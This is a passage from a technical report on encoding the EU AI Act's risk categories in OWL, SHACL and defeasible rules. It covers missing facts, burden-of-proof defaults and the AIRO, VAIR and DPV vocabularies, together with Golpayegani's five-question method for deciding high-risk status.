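Now *Compliant* is unsatisfiable, which shows the conflict, while people outside the class can still break the rules. Robaldo and Pozzato describe a 2023 proposal by Francesconi and Governatori that also uses OWL classes to pick out those who comply with a norm. This approach can miss the many conflicts that arise only in particular circumstances, such as a fire and a storm together, because the encoder has to think of the combination before the reasoner can test it.

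Some rules conflict only in certain circumstances. In another of Robaldo and Pozzato's examples, drivers must pay £3 at a parking meter, the meter accepts only cash, and a later law prohibits paying in cash. The two rules are compatible wherever a meter takes cards. A consistency check can find the conflict only if the ontology includes facts about meters, which no statute contains. Either replacing the meter or amending the law would resolve it.

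Legislators found one such conflict around the AI Act and resolved it with an exception. Providers of high-risk systems have to look for bias, which may require data about people's ethnicity or health, and data protection law restricts the processing of such data. The Act therefore permits this processing under strict safeguards, and in the July 2026 amendment the European Union extended the permission to deployers and to other AI systems and models. A reasoner could have found this conflict only if someone had already written down that detecting certain biases requires sensitive data, and a person who knows that needs little further reasoning to see the conflict.

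The ECB describes a remaining conflict. The models banks use to calculate their capital requirements are not supposed to count as high-risk, while systems that score individuals' creditworthiness do. Yet banking law requires the capital models to play an essential role in approving credit, so the two are closely linked. If one piece of software did both jobs, an OWL encoding would produce a clash between the categories, provided someone tested the overlap. The ECB also worries that a bank supervisor and a market surveillance authority could give the same bank conflicting guidance, a problem that no encoding of the text would contain. It concedes that exchanging information would not remove the root cause, which lies in how the laws fit together.

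Some researchers have built tools specifically to find conflicts between duties. Robaldo and Pozzato's ontology uses RDF, a standard format for data on the web, and the query language SPARQL to represent a conflict explicitly, so that software can report it without treating it as a contradiction. *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that searches for models, as the method in this section does. Besides inconsistency, it checks for redundant rules, rules so strict that they stop a machine from doing its job, and rules too weak to address the concern behind them. A typical rule requires a care robot to start dressing a patient within ten minutes of a request unless the curtains are open. In nine case studies with 233 such rules, teams that included lawyers, ethicists and engineers found 62 problems,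 and the tool traced each one to the rules that caused it. Those teams could rewrite a faulty rule themselves, but someone who finds a conflict in the AI Act can only report it to the legislators.

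## Missing facts and the open-world assumption

A reasoner works with the facts people have entered, and real records have gaps. Under the open-world assumption, it treats a statement it can neither prove nor disprove as unknown, while under the closed-world assumption, it treats any statement it cannot prove as false. The closed-world assumption suits a train timetable, where no listing for 3 a.m. means that no train runs then. The open-world assumption suits a patient's file, which may list no penicillin allergy because nobody asked about one.

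OWL makes the open-world assumption, while databases usually make the closed-world one. *Using Description Logics for RDF Constraint Checking and Closed-World Recognition* (Patel-Schneider, 2014) illustrates the difference with a record that lists two friends for John, Bill and Willy. On a closed-world reading, John has exactly two friends. An OWL reasoner cannot conclude this, because John may have friends whom nobody recorded. Bill and Willy may also be the same person, because OWL does not make the unique-name assumption that different names refer to different things.

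OWL does not assume that different names refer to different things, so a mistake in the data can produce a strange inference instead of an error message. Suppose an ontology allows each AI system only one provider, and the record for a CV sorter names two: the vendor, and an employer that later changed the system's purpose. A database with the same limit would reject the record, but an OWL reasoner infers that the vendor and the employer are the same company. It reports a contradiction only if someone has declared them different.

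### A job-application tool with one blank field

The tool that flags missing fields in job applications shows what a gap does to the high-risk test. The ABox places the tool in *AnnexIIISystem* and in *MeetsFilterCondition*, but this time nobody has recorded whether it profiles people. The OWL definition was:

HighRiskByUse ≡ AnnexIIISystem ⊓ (¬MeetsFilterCondition ⊔ ∃profiles.NaturalPerson)

The tool meets a filter condition, so whether it is high-risk depends on whether it profiles anyone. In some models, it profiles an applicant whom the record doesn't name, so it belongs to *HighRiskByUse*. In others, it profiles nobody and doesn't belong to that class. The reasoner derives only conclusions that hold in every model, so it derives neither "high-risk" nor "not high-risk".

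Not every blank has this effect. If the record shows profiling but leaves the filter condition blank, the reasoner still derives "high-risk", because filling in the blank would not change the answer. It can also reason by cases. For example, a vendor might disclose that every installation runs one of two add-ons, but not which one. One add-on ranks applicants, which fails the filter, and the other predicts their reliability, which is profiling. The reasoner derives "high-risk" because the product is high-risk with either add-on, whereas a spreadsheet that combined two cells marked "unknown" would only return "unknown".

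An undecided result doesn't help a company filling in a compliance form, because the company has to know whether to prepare for the high-risk duties. The way software displays the result can make this worse. A program that lists the company's high-risk products will typically query the reasoner for the members of *HighRiskByUse*, and the undecided tool won't be on the list. A manager who concludes from this that the tool isn't high-risk has made the closed-world assumption without noticing. A safer program checks separately whether the tool is provably in the class and whether it is provably outside it.

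An auditor who reviews 200 product records has good reason to prefer the undecided result, because it distinguishes products that somebody examined and found harmless from those that nobody examined. If blanks count as "no", the two look alike, and providers have a reason to leave awkward fields empty. The reasoner can also help the auditor choose what to ask. The auditor adds "it profiles someone" as a trial fact, then replaces it with "it profiles nobody", and sees whether the classification changes. It changes for the job-application tool but not for a film recommender that the record places outside Annex III, so the auditor can skip the question for the recommender.

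### Filling the gap

The most direct remedy is an explicit negative fact. The input is a statement that the tool profiles nobody, where ∈ means "belongs to":

tool ∈ ¬∃profiles.NaturalPerson

The output is "not high-risk". OWL also allows negative facts about particular pairs, such as "the tool does not profile Anna", but it is easy to infer too much from them. A thousand such facts, one for each applicant in a database, don't establish whether the tool profiles applicant 1,001 or the recruiters. A worse error occurs when a web form records the general negative fact, that the tool profiles no one, whenever someone leaves the box empty. The ontology then contains a statement that no person made, and nobody can tell it apart from a deliberate one.

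A closure axiom instead declares that a list is complete. Patel-Schneider closes John's record by adding that all his friends belong to the set {Bill, Willy} and that Bill and Willy are different people. For the job-application tool, the encoder could close the list of functions:

tool ∈ ∀hasFunction.{fieldCheck, formReturn}

The ontology must include statements that the tool has no functions besides checking fields and returning forms, that neither function involves profiling, and that a system profiles people only through one of its functions. From these statements, the reasoner derives that the tool profiles nobody and is not high-risk.

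In the next release, the vendor adds a forecast of which applicants will reply late, and someone records the new function but forgets to update the closure axiom. Since OWL has no unique-name assumption, the reasoner infers that the forecast is the same function as either the field check or the form return, and it still derives "not high-risk". If the encoder had declared the three functions different from one another, the outdated axiom would have caused a contradiction that people would notice. Patel-Schneider calls adding such axioms by hand "tedious and error-prone".

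Rule languages offer a more convenient method, negation as failure, in which failing to prove a statement licenses a conclusion. Governatori and Maher (2017), in *Annotated Defeasible Logic*, write the operator as *fail*. In simplified notation, an encoder might use it like this:

AnnexIIIUse(x), MeetsFilterCondition(x), fail ProfilesPeople(x) ⇒ Exempt(x)

The input is this rule and the incomplete record. The logic establishes that it has no proof of profiling, and the output is that the tool is exempt. But the encoder could equally have written:

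AnnexIIIUse(x), MeetsFilterCondition(x), ShownNotToProfile(x) ⇒ Exempt(x)

AnnexIIIUse(x), fail Exempt(x) ⇒ HighRiskByUse(x)

Now the same blank field makes the tool high-risk. Both versions look like fair paraphrases of "exempt unless it profiles people", and a lawyer reviewing them could easily miss that they favour opposite parties when the information is missing.

The three defeasible rules for the use route also contain such defaults. Rule r₃ requires proof of profiling, so if that field is blank, r₂ defeats r₁ and the tool is not high-risk. If the filter condition is blank instead, r₂ does not apply and r₁ makes the tool high-risk. The first gap therefore helps the provider and the second hurts it, though an encoder who merely followed the order of the sentences in Article 6 never chose these outcomes.

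A closed-world reading can make a check stricter or more lenient, depending on the rule. In an example by Patel-Schneider, the data doesn't include the fact that a college called Reindeer Poly is a research organization, so it counts as not being one. A graduate student there therefore breaks the rule that graduate students must enrol at research organizations. A professor affiliated with Reindeer Poly and one other institution satisfies the rule that professors may be affiliated with at most one research organization, but perhaps only because that fact is missing.

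### Asking for evidence with SHACL

SHACL, the Shapes Constraint Language, checks RDF data and reports gaps without filling them. According to W3C's *Shapes Constraint Language*, a SHACL validator takes a data graph of facts and a shapes graph of conditions those facts must meet, and produces a validation report.

In W3C's SHACL example, validation finds four violations in data about three people. Alice's social security number contains a letter, and Bob has two social security numbers. Calvin has a birth date, which is a violation because the shape is "closed" and allows only the properties it lists. He also works for something that the data do not classify as a company. It may well be one, but SHACL treats the missing classification as a violation.

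For the job-application tool, a shape could require every member of *AnnexIIISystem* to have exactly one profiling statement, with a yes-or-no answer and reasons. The report would then identify the tool as the item that failed, the profiling statement as the property concerned, and the minimum count as the broken condition. It can include a message in plain language, as W3C's *SHACL Core* (2026), a working draft for the next version, illustrates. The corresponding OWL axiom would produce no complaint:

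AnnexIIISystem ⊑ ∃hasProfilingStatement.Statement

From this, a reasoner infers that the tool does have a profiling statement, one that nobody has entered.

Using SHACL can lead to two further errors. One is to treat a passed check as proof that the facts are right, even though a provider who answers "no" and types "n/a" under reasons may pass. The other, which is harder to spot, is to miss that a shape checked nothing. A shape finds its targets through the classes recorded in the data and their subclasses, and W3C does not require the software to do any other inference. If the record gives only the tool's purpose and relies on an OWL reasoner to infer *AnnexIIISystem*, the shape has nothing to check and the report shows no violations.

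W3C permits validators to take the ontology into account, but this is difficult. Oudshoorn, Ortiz and Šimkus (2025), in *SHACL validation in the presence of ontologies*, show why with the example of another John, a pet owner whose pet Ace is a hamster. The ontology adds that every pet owner has a pet, and the shape requires all of John's pets to be hamsters. John passes if the validator checks only the data. If the shape had to hold in every OWL model, he would fail, because in some models he also owns a dog. He would also fail under another common method, which creates a new, unnamed pet for him even though Ace already satisfies the axiom.

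Oudshoorn and colleagues instead validate against a model that adds as few objects as possible, so that Ace is enough. In the worst case, validation time grows exponentially with the combined size of the data, ontology and shapes, even for very simple ontologies. If the ontology and shapes stay fixed, it grows only polynomially with the size of the data. The method works only for ontologies that never force a choice between alternatives. This rules out the current definition of *HighRiskByUse*, because an Annex III system must either meet a filter condition or be high-risk.

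For the AI Act's categories it is probably enough to run the two tools one after the other:

1. The OWL reasoner derives class memberships from the recorded facts, and the software adds those of named systems to the data.
2. The software asks the reasoner whether the product is provably high-risk and whether it is provably not.
3. SHACL checks whether the data contain the explanations that an exemption requires: which filter condition applies and why, and why the product does no profiling.
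4. The software answers "yes" if the product is provably high-risk. It answers "no" only if the product is provably not high-risk and the explanations are complete. Otherwise it answers "unknown" and lists what is missing.

For the job-application tool, with the filter condition fully documented, the result depends on the record about profiling:

| Profiling record | OWL reasoner | SHACL report | Answer to "Is it high-risk?" |
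|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | Neither conclusion | Profiling statement missing | Unknown |
| "No", without reasons | Not high-risk | Reasons missing | Unknown |
| "No", with reasons | Not high-risk | Complete | No |
| "Yes" | High-risk | Makes no difference | Yes |

"Unknown" is an acceptable answer while a company is still developing a product, but it cannot be the final one, because the European Commission's draft guidelines require the provider to assess the intended use before placing the system on the market. If facts are still missing at that point, somebody has to bear the consequences, and OWL does not help decide who that should be.

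### Silence that counts against the provider

Suppose a company sells a general office assistant. Its website presents the assistant as suited to any task, and none of its materials mention recruitment. Under paragraph 12 of the European Commission's draft guidelines from May 2026, the assistant counts as intended for sorting job applications. But an OWL reasoner would treat this as unknown, and a database would treat it as false.

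The company's materials present the assistant as broadly applicable without consistently excluding high-risk uses, and that is enough to bring those uses into its intended purpose, whether or not the company had them in mind. As a rule:

PresentedAsBroad(x), AnnexIIIPurpose(u), fail ConsistentlyExcludes(x, u) ⇒ IntendedFor(x, u)

Much of the difficulty is in *ConsistentlyExcludes*. The Commission expects providers to describe any limits clearly and concretely across all their materials, including instructions, contracts, terms of service, advertising and technical documentation, so a single exclusion clause shouldn't satisfy the condition. The draft adds that the paragraph applies "in particular" where high-risk uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. The rule above leaves this out because the phrase identifies the clearest cases without limiting the paragraph to them.

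The law firm DLA Piper concludes in *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) that paragraph 12 effectively creates a presumption against broadly marketed systems, which may be difficult to escape. Many providers advertise general-purpose tools for recruitment, legal research or public-sector decisions, all of which relate to Annex III.

The default also affects who has the duties, because Article 25 passes the provider's role to an employer who makes an ordinary system high-risk by changing its purpose. If the office assistant counts as intended for recruitment, an employer who uses it to sort CVs has arguably not changed its purpose, and the vendor remains the provider. If the vendor had consistently excluded recruitment, the same employer would probably have taken on the provider's duties. An encoding with the wrong default could therefore assign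 the duties to the wrong company.

Yet failing to mention a use does not always count against the provider. The materials for the job-application tool don't mention credit scoring, and nobody would call it a credit scorer. The European Commission states that a system whose intended purpose doesn't include an Annex III use is not "intended to be used" for it. The database's answer is therefore right for a narrowly presented product, and the single property *IntendedFor* needs different defaults for different products.

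This is why no single setting works for all unmentioned uses. If they always counted as intended, a spelling checker would be classified as a credit scorer, an exam marker and a border-control system until its provider disclaimed each use. If they never counted as intended, providers with the vaguest product descriptions would have the lightest duties. If they were always treated as unknown, the software could hardly ever clear a product, because no provider lists everything that a product is not for.

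### Closing the world by burden of proof

Courts have to decide cases with missing or conflicting evidence, so lawyers have long used the burden of proof to choose defaults. *Burden of Persuasion in Argumentation* (Calegari and Sartor, 2020) distinguishes two burdens. A party with the burden of production has to provide some evidence for a claim. A party with the burden of persuasion loses on that claim if the evidence remains inconclusive.

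In one example, a patient has suffered harm, and the doctor is liable unless she proves that she was not negligent. Showing that she followed the medical guidelines would prove this, but it is uncertain whether she did, so she loses. In another example, a woman has shot a robber, and it is uncertain whether he was threatening her with a gun. She goes free because the prosecution had to prove that she did not act in self-defence.

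Calegari and Sartor compute these results in two stages. They first label every argument as accepted, rejected or undecided, ignoring the burdens. They then resolve the undecided arguments according to who had to persuade whom. Without the second stage, both the doctor's liability and the murder charge would stay undecided.

The same order would suit software for the AI Act. OWL and SHACL come first and return "yes", "no" or "unknown". A separate layer of rules then resolves the unknowns, provision by provision, according to who has to prove what. An auditor can look at the results before that layer, while a compliance officer sees the results after it along with the defaults that produced them. For several parts of the Act, the defaults would be:

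| Missing fact | Default | Who has to show otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a narrowly presented tool is also intended for an Annex III use | It is not | The authority |
| Whether a broadly presented system is intended for high-risk uses | It is | The provider |
| Whether an Annex III system meets a filter condition | It does not | The provider |
| Whether a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has high-impact capabilities | It does | The provider |
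| Whether a system that conforms to harmonised standards meets the requirements they cover | It does | The authority |

The entry on filter conditions follows the draft guidelines, which let providers exempt a system if they "can demonstrate" that a condition applies. The entry on standards comes from the Act, which presumes that high-risk systems conforming to published harmonised standards comply with the matching requirements. This default is narrow because only one such standard, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026. The European Commission presents its code of practice for general-purpose models as a comparable tool, but following the code does not create a presumption, so an encoder should not apply the same default to it. The entries that name the authority are inferences from the defaults, since whoever disputes a default normally has to provide the evidence.

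Description logics with "closed predicates" let an encoder declare that the data list every member of some classes, while leaving other classes open. *Consistent Query Answering over SHACL Constraints* (2024) interprets SHACL validation this way, treating the classes and properties in the data as closed and the shape names as open.

A default adopted for one provision can have unintended effects on another. Governatori and Maher describe a defendant with equally reliable evidence for and against him, whom the presumption of innocence makes "not guilty". If an encoder writes a rule for compensating wrongly accused people as "whoever is not guilty receives compensation", this defendant would receive money although nobody had established his innocence. Their logic prevents this by letting the compensation rule require stricter proof of "not guilty" than the verdict does.

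An encoding of the AI Act can go wrong in the same way. If the provider of the job-application tool doesn't explain why it does no profiling, the encoder may want the exemption to fail. Entering "the tool profiles people" as a fact would achieve this quickly, but any data protection rules about profiling in the same ontology would then apply too, based only on a missing explanation. It is better to record only that the exemption failed for lack of evidence. Calegari and Sartor's model allows this separation, since one can accept that the doctor was negligent and still be unsure whether she followed the guidelines.

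How much proof is needed can also depend on the legal consequence. In another example from Governatori and Maher, someone who injured a weaker person claims self-defence, and nobody can establish whether there was a threat. A credible argument that the injury was unjustified is enough for civil liability but not for a criminal conviction. Similarly, a missing explanation about profiling might be enough to deny a provider the exemption. A fine for misclassifying the system to circumvent the rules would presumably require more proof, because the draft guidelines make that penalty depend on a finding by the authority.

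Profiling itself is the hardest fact to place. By the usual principle, as Calegari and Sartor state it, the party relying on a rule has to produce evidence for its conditions, and the opponent for its exceptions. Article 6(3) states the point about profiling as an exception to the exemption, which would leave the evidence to the authority. But the European Commission expects the provider's assessment to explain why the system does no profiling, so at least the burden of production appears to rest with the provider. To reflect this, an encoder can add a condition to r₂:

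r₂: AnnexIIIUse(x), MeetsFilterCondition(x), ExplainsNoProfiling(x) ⇒ ¬HighRiskByUse(x)

With the explanation missing, r₂ no longer applies, and r₁ makes the tool high-risk.

Now suppose that the provider gives an explanation, and a researcher's tests suggest that the tool rates applicants' reliability after all. The draft guidelines do not settle who bears the remaining doubt. The rules do settle it, by accident. As long as the logic cannot prove profiling, r₃ stays inactive and r₂ exempts the tool, so the provider wins. An encoder who doesn't want to decide this can add a defeater, the type of rule that blocks a conclusion without establishing one:

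r₅: AnnexIIIUse(x), ProfilingDisputed(x) ⇝ HighRiskByUse(x)

If neither r₅ nor r₂ outranks the other, r₅ blocks "not high-risk", and r₂ still prevents r₁ from establishing "high-risk". The tool remains unclassified until someone resolves the dispute, most likely the market surveillance authority, which can evaluate the system itself.

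## Existing ontologies and vocabularies for the AI Act

The best-developed ontologies for the AI Act come from a group around Delaram Golpayegani at the ADAPT Centre in Dublin. They work mainly as vocabularies, with hundreds of terms for describing AI systems and their risks. A separate set of SHACL shapes contains the conditions that make a system high-risk and tests descriptions written with those terms.

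### AIRO and VAIR

*AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues, 2026) describes two complementary resources. The AI Risk Ontology (AIRO) has 56 classes for general concepts, such as AI system, purpose, risk and impact, and 64 properties that relate them. The Vocabulary of AI Risks (VAIR) adds 402 more specific classes, including 118 purposes, 44 sources of risk and 32 capabilities. A company could use AIRO to record that its product is an AI system with a technique, a domain and a purpose, and then pick "deep learning", "education" and "detecting prohibited behaviour during test" from VAIR. The group began with a single ontology in 2021 and later split it because the general concepts hardly changed between drafts of the Act, while the lists of specific terms kept changing.

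AIRO takes its definitions of AI system, provider, deployer, operator and general-purpose AI model from Article 3 of the Act. Another 13 definitions come from ISO standards, because the European standards meant to support the Act were not ready. The two sources sometimes differ. For example, the Act defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm, while the ISO vocabulary defines it as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, and that effect can be good. AIRO instead defines risk as a state of uncertainty that could lead to harm. Anyone who reuses AIRO for legal work therefore has to check which of its definitions come from the Act.

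These definitions are text for people to read. Unlike the earlier OWL definition of *AISystem*, AIRO does not break Article 3(1) into conditions, so a reasoner cannot use it to decide whether a bank's scorecard is an AI system. The reasoner can only draw simpler conclusions from the hierarchy, such as that a threat is a source of risk. VAIR is also a hierarchy, and a term's presence in it does not show that the Act covers it, because the group deliberately kept some purposes for completeness after legislators dropped them from Annex III before the final text.

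### The Data Privacy Vocabulary

The Data Privacy Vocabulary (DPV) has a wider scope. It is developed by a W3C community group, the DPVCG, which started in 2019 with terms for documenting how companies process personal data, mainly under the GDPR. In release 2.0, DPVCG (2024) extended the vocabulary to laws that regulate more than personal data, such as the AI Act. DPVCG's extension for the Act, *EU Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act)*, provides terms for systems, purposes, risks, roles, documents and assessments. Golpayegani (2024) wrote the extension's first release, and the group adopted concepts from AIRO and VAIR after discussing them.

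*AI Cards* and the SHACL tests use AIRO and VAIR directly, but DPV has an advantage for a company subject to several laws. The provider of a CV sorter can describe the applicants' personal data once and use the description for both the GDPR and the AI Act. *Developing an Ontology for AI Act Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments* (2025) explains that DPV has separate extensions for technology, risk and AI, and a separate namespace for each law's terms. Most descriptions of the technology should therefore not need to change when a law does.

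DPVCG writes its terms in RDFS and SKOS, two W3C languages that are much simpler than OWL. RDFS can define one class as a subclass of another, and SKOS organizes terms as in a thesaurus. Neither can combine several conditions into a definition or specify that two classes have no members in common, so DPV alone could not express the high-risk test. DPV also has less official standing than its web address suggests. DPVCG's *Legal Concepts Specification* (2024), the extension for laws and authorities in general, carries a notice that it is neither a W3C standard nor on track to become one. The AI Act extension is a report from the same community group.

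### AI Cards and other documentation tools

*AI Cards* (2024) presents a framework for summarizing one use of an AI system, including its technical details, context and risk management. Each card has a visual version for people and a machine-readable version built with AIRO and VAIR. Software can fill in the visual version by querying the machine-readable one. A card records facts about a system but does not classify it.

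| Resource | Language | Version | Licence | What it contains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIRO | OWL 2 | 1.0 | CC BY 4.0 | General concepts and relations, defined in text |
| VAIR | OWL 2 and SKOS | 1 | CC BY 4.0 | Hierarchies of specific terms |
| AI Act extension of DPV | RDFS and SKOS | 2.2 | W3C Software and Document License | Terms for the Act, linked to terms for data protection |
| AI Cards | RDF, with terms from AIRO and VAIR | 2024 | CC BY 4.0 | A template for describing one use |

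The same group has built tools for related tasks. *Semantic Frameworks to Support the EU AI Act's Risk Management and Documentation* (Golpayegani, 2025) presents AIUP, which lets a provider state intended and excluded uses as a policy that software can read, and AICat, a format for catalogues such as the EU's database of high-risk systems. *The Trustworthy AI Requirements* (Lewis, 2023) presents TAIR, an ontology for linking the Act's requirements to standards, so that someone encoding the Act can record which clause is meant to satisfy which article.

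Golpayegani warns that AIRO and VAIR cover only part of the technical documentation that Annex IV requires for high-risk systems. They cannot describe activities over a system's lifetime, such as monitoring after release.

### Five questions about a use

Golpayegani's method for deciding high-risk status first appeared in *To Be High-Risk, or Not To Be* (2023), and her thesis brought it up to the Act's final text. Golpayegani went through the 25 uses in Annex III by hand, marked the features that make each one high-risk, and looked for the smallest set of features that still distinguished the uses from one another. Five remained:

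1. In which domain do people use the system?
2. What is the purpose of using it?
3. Which capability does it employ for that purpose?
4. Who deploys it?
5. Who is subject to it?

Each use in Annex III then becomes a combination of permitted answers, with "any" where the annex sets no condition. Here are three of them:

| Question | Recruitment, point 4(a) | Exam monitoring, point 3(d) | Police profiling, point 6(e) |
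|---|---|---|---|
| Domain | Employment | Education | Law enforcement |
| Purpose | Recruiting; selecting or evaluating candidates; placing targeted job adverts; analysing, screening or filtering applications; evaluating interviews | Monitoring or detecting prohibited behaviour during tests | Detecting, investigating or prosecuting criminal offences |
| Capability | Any | Any | Profiling |
| Deployer | Any | An educational or training institution | A law enforcement authority, its agent or an EU body |
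| Subject | A natural person, including an actual or potential applicant | A student | A natural person |

A system matches a column only if it has a permitted answer in every row. Suppose a retailer buys a CV sorter that ranks applicants for shop jobs. The domain is employment, the purpose is filtering job applications, the capability is ranking text, the deployer is the retailer, and the subjects are job applicants. All five answers fit point 4(a), two of them because the annex permits any answer there. The sorter fails the other two columns on the domain alone. Written in description logic, the condition for point 4(a) is:

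AISystem ⊓ ∃domain.Employment ⊓ ∃purpose.RecruitmentPurpose ⊓ ∃subject.NaturalPerson

*RecruitmentPurpose* is short for the union of the purposes in the table, and applicants count as natural persons.

Golpayegani encodes the combinations in SHACL, partly because a SHACL validator always returns yes or no. The validator gives details only when data fail a test, so Golpayegani writes the shapes in reverse. The shape for point 4(a) requires that a system *not* match the combination. The CV sorter fails, and the report lists the point of Annex III that it matched. A violation therefore means "high-risk", which may confuse anyone used to SHACL reports where it means a data error.

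In the ADAPT Centre's web form, *Is My AI System High-Risk?*, users answer the five questions by choosing from VAIR. The software converts the answers into an RDF description, checks it against the shapes and returns "high-risk" or "not high-risk". The ADAPT Centre presents the result as guidance rather than legal advice. According to Golpayegani, three other online checkers available in 2024 mostly repeated the Act's wording and did not publish their code, so the five questions were an advance in openness.

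### Missing exceptions, blank fields and second purposes

The combinations cover only the first step of the high-risk test. Golpayegani's thesis describes the Article 6(3) filter but leaves it out of the conditions for Annex III. The tool that flags missing fields in job applications therefore matches point 4(a), even though the filter would exempt it. In the notation of the defeasible rules, the method encodes r₁ but not r₂ or r₃. A "high-risk" result is best read as "listed in Annex III", and the provider still has to apply the filter.

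Some combinations are also broader than the law. Point 1(a) of Annex III covers remote biometric identification, which means identifying people without their active involvement, typically at a distance. The published combination requires only "remote identification *or* biometric identification", so it would also match an office door that identifies employees when they press a finger on a reader, even though this is not remote identification. Replacing "or" with "and" would bring the condition closer to the text.

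A less visible problem affects the SHACL shape that the thesis prints for point 6(e). For each question, the shape uses SHACL's class constraint, which requires *every* recorded answer to belong to the given class. That corresponds to ∀purpose.C, whereas the condition in Annex III corresponds to ∃purpose.C, at least one purpose of the right kind. The difference has two consequences:

- "Every answer is of the right kind" is true when there are no answers. A record that declares something to be an AI system and leaves everything else blank satisfies all the conditions, so the validator reports it as high-risk police software.
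- A system with one listed purpose and one unlisted purpose does not match. If a police force used the same profiling software to investigate crimes and to plan staff rotas, recording the second purpose would remove the warning about the first.

Real descriptions often contain several purposes. One of the group's examples is Proctify, an invented program that monitors students through their webcams during online exams. Its record lists three purposes: detecting prohibited behaviour during a test, analysing facial behaviour and analysing video. Only the first is in Annex III, so a shape for point 3(d) written on the same pattern would probably miss the program.

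The web form avoids the first problem because it requires an answer to each question. For other records, SHACL's "qualified" constraints solve both problems because they can require at least one value from a class and ignore the rest. A blank record would then count as not high-risk, the closed-world default, so the software would still need a separate check for missing answers.

### Products and prohibited practices

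The five questions do not work as well for the rest of the Act. Golpayegani tried them on two of the product laws in Annex I, those for toys and for medical devices, and had to add a sixth, about the form in which the system reaches the market. Without it, one cannot distinguish an AI toy from an AI component that keeps a toy safe. Even with the sixth question, the answers do not show whether the product needs a third-party conformity assessment, the other condition in Article 6(1). Golpayegani did not attempt the remaining product laws, which require specialist knowledge of each sector.

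Golpayegani, Pandit and Lewis, in *Semantic Patterns of Prohibited AI Systems in the EU AI Act*, apply the approach to the practices that Article 5 bans. They found the deployer irrelevant here, but needed to know which data the system processes, where people use it and what harm it risks. They describe that harm by its direct consequence, its eventual impact, the severity of that impact and the people affected.

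One example is a chatbot that impersonates a user's friend to commit fraud. It has a deceptive capability, the consequence is that the victim is tricked into transferring money, and the impact is a severe financial loss. If the record contains all of this, software can match the chatbot to Article 5(1)(a), which prohibits manipulative and deceptive techniques that cause significant harm. Software can apply the rule easily, but somebody has to carry out a risk assessment first, and that assessment requires most of the legal judgement.

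The encoding also has to express "significant" as a number or a label. In the published rule, the severity must be "extremely high". A record that rated the victim's loss as "high" would not match, although a court could well find such a loss significant. Golpayegani and colleagues say that lawyers and policymakers still need to review their interpretation. They also wrote the rule in N3, a language for if-then rules, because the nested SHACL version was hard to read.

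### Competency questions, example cases and a survey

The group used several kinds of evaluation. The first was a set of competency questions, which an ontology's designers decide in advance that it must be able to answer, such as "Who is the deployer of the AI system?" AIRO has a class and a relation for each of the five questions, and VAIR contains every answer that the Annex III combinations need. This shows that the vocabulary is large enough for the task, but not that the combinations match the law, because the questions and the vocabulary both came from the same analysis of the Act.

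Golpayegani and colleagues then described three systems with AIRO and VAIR. Besides Proctify, they chose two from a public collection of AI incidents:

- Uber's identity check compared drivers' faces with their registered accounts. Drivers could lose their contracts and licences if the software failed to recognize them twice in a row, and reports of failures mostly concerned ethnic minorities and other vulnerable groups.
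- VioGén estimates how likely a victim of gender violence in Spain is to be attacked again by the same person, and the police use its score to decide on protection. It probably falls under two entries in Annex III, one on assessing the risk of becoming a victim of crime and one on eligibility for public assistance.

All three could be expressed, including the fact that police officers usually trusted VioGén's score even when there were warning signs. But the systems selected were already likely to be high-risk, and three positive cases cannot show how often the method flags a system wrongly. Golpayegani did include negative cases when testing the SHACL shapes, running each shape on two invented descriptions, one that should match and one that should not. But these descriptions were complete and simple, so they would not reveal the problems with blank fields and second purposes.

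The group checked both ontologies with two reasoners, FaCT++ and HermiT, and found them logically consistent, though this does not show that the terms are right. OOPS!, an automated scanner for common design faults, found that disjointness axioms were missing. The group left them out because members of some classes can overlap, which is reasonable for roles, since one company can be both a provider and a deployer. Omitting the axioms makes the vocabulary flexible, but it also means that a reasoner will not detect many mistaken records.

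Experts reviewed parts of the work. Three researchers at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, helped design AI Cards, and the group discussed the framework with nine of the centre's experts in all. Golpayegani notes that the experts gave personal opinions, not the Commission's position. DPVCG's members also reviewed AIRO and VAIR when they adopted concepts from them.

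Golpayegani also surveyed 50 people about AI Cards: 23 students, 18 academics and 9 people from industry, policy and standards bodies. 86% of them found the visual version useful for presenting key information about an AI system and its risks. The framework averaged about 63 on the System Usability Scale, a standard questionnaire scored from 0 to 100. Golpayegani calls this fairly good, though usability researchers usually treat 68 as average. Participants looked at a finished example and did not fill in a card themselves, so the survey measures whether the cards seem useful but gives little evidence of how hard they are to complete.

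Other researchers have reused this work more than they have tested it. Golpayegani and colleagues examined 63 works that cite the original AIRO paper and 58 that cite the VAIR paper, with 10 on both lists. Twenty-two works on the first list reuse AIRO, and eight on the second reuse VAIR. IBM researchers built on AIRO for an AI risk management system, and a team at Nokia Bell Labs adopted the five questions in a series of papers. Only two of the works evaluate the contributions of Golpayegani and colleagues. One tested the five-question structure with AI practitioners and compliance experts while designing an impact assessment template, which supports using the questions to describe a use of AI.

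None of these evaluations compares the method's answers with independent legal judgements. Golpayegani acknowledged this gap in 2025 and expected that independently assessed real cases might not exist for several years. The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 are a partial substitute because they classify many concrete examples, and even a few of these would be informative. For example, the guidelines exempt a tool that checks an applicant's bar membership, but the tool would match the combination for recruitment.

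### The 2025 guidelines and the 2026 amendment

Golpayegani and colleagues followed the Act through seven versions, from the Commission's proposal of April 2021 to the final text of July 2024, and their 2026 description of AIRO and VAIR does not go beyond that text. An archived copy of the ontology file, Golpayegani's *AIRO* (2023), lists its last change as 25 May 2024, and the page for *VAIR (Vocabulary of AI Risks)* by Golpayegani, Pandit and Lewis still labels version 1 an "Unofficial Draft". The detailed analysis of technical documentation behind AI Cards uses the 2021 proposal, because experts at the Joint Research Centre had validated that version. Golpayegani expects the necessary changes to be small.

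The Commission's 2025 guidelines have had little effect on these resources so far. The chatbot example comes from the February 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices, but Golpayegani and colleagues left the rest of that document for future work. AIRO has no obvious place for the guidelines on AI systems and on general-purpose models, since it defines AI systems only in text and does not cover the rules for general-purpose models.

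The group's 2026 paper mentions the July 2026 amendment as a source of uncertainty but does not incorporate it. This omission already has a practical effect for prohibited practices, because the published patterns cover the eight original bans but not the newer ban on nudification apps. The new definition of a safety component matters less, since the group never encoded the full product route.

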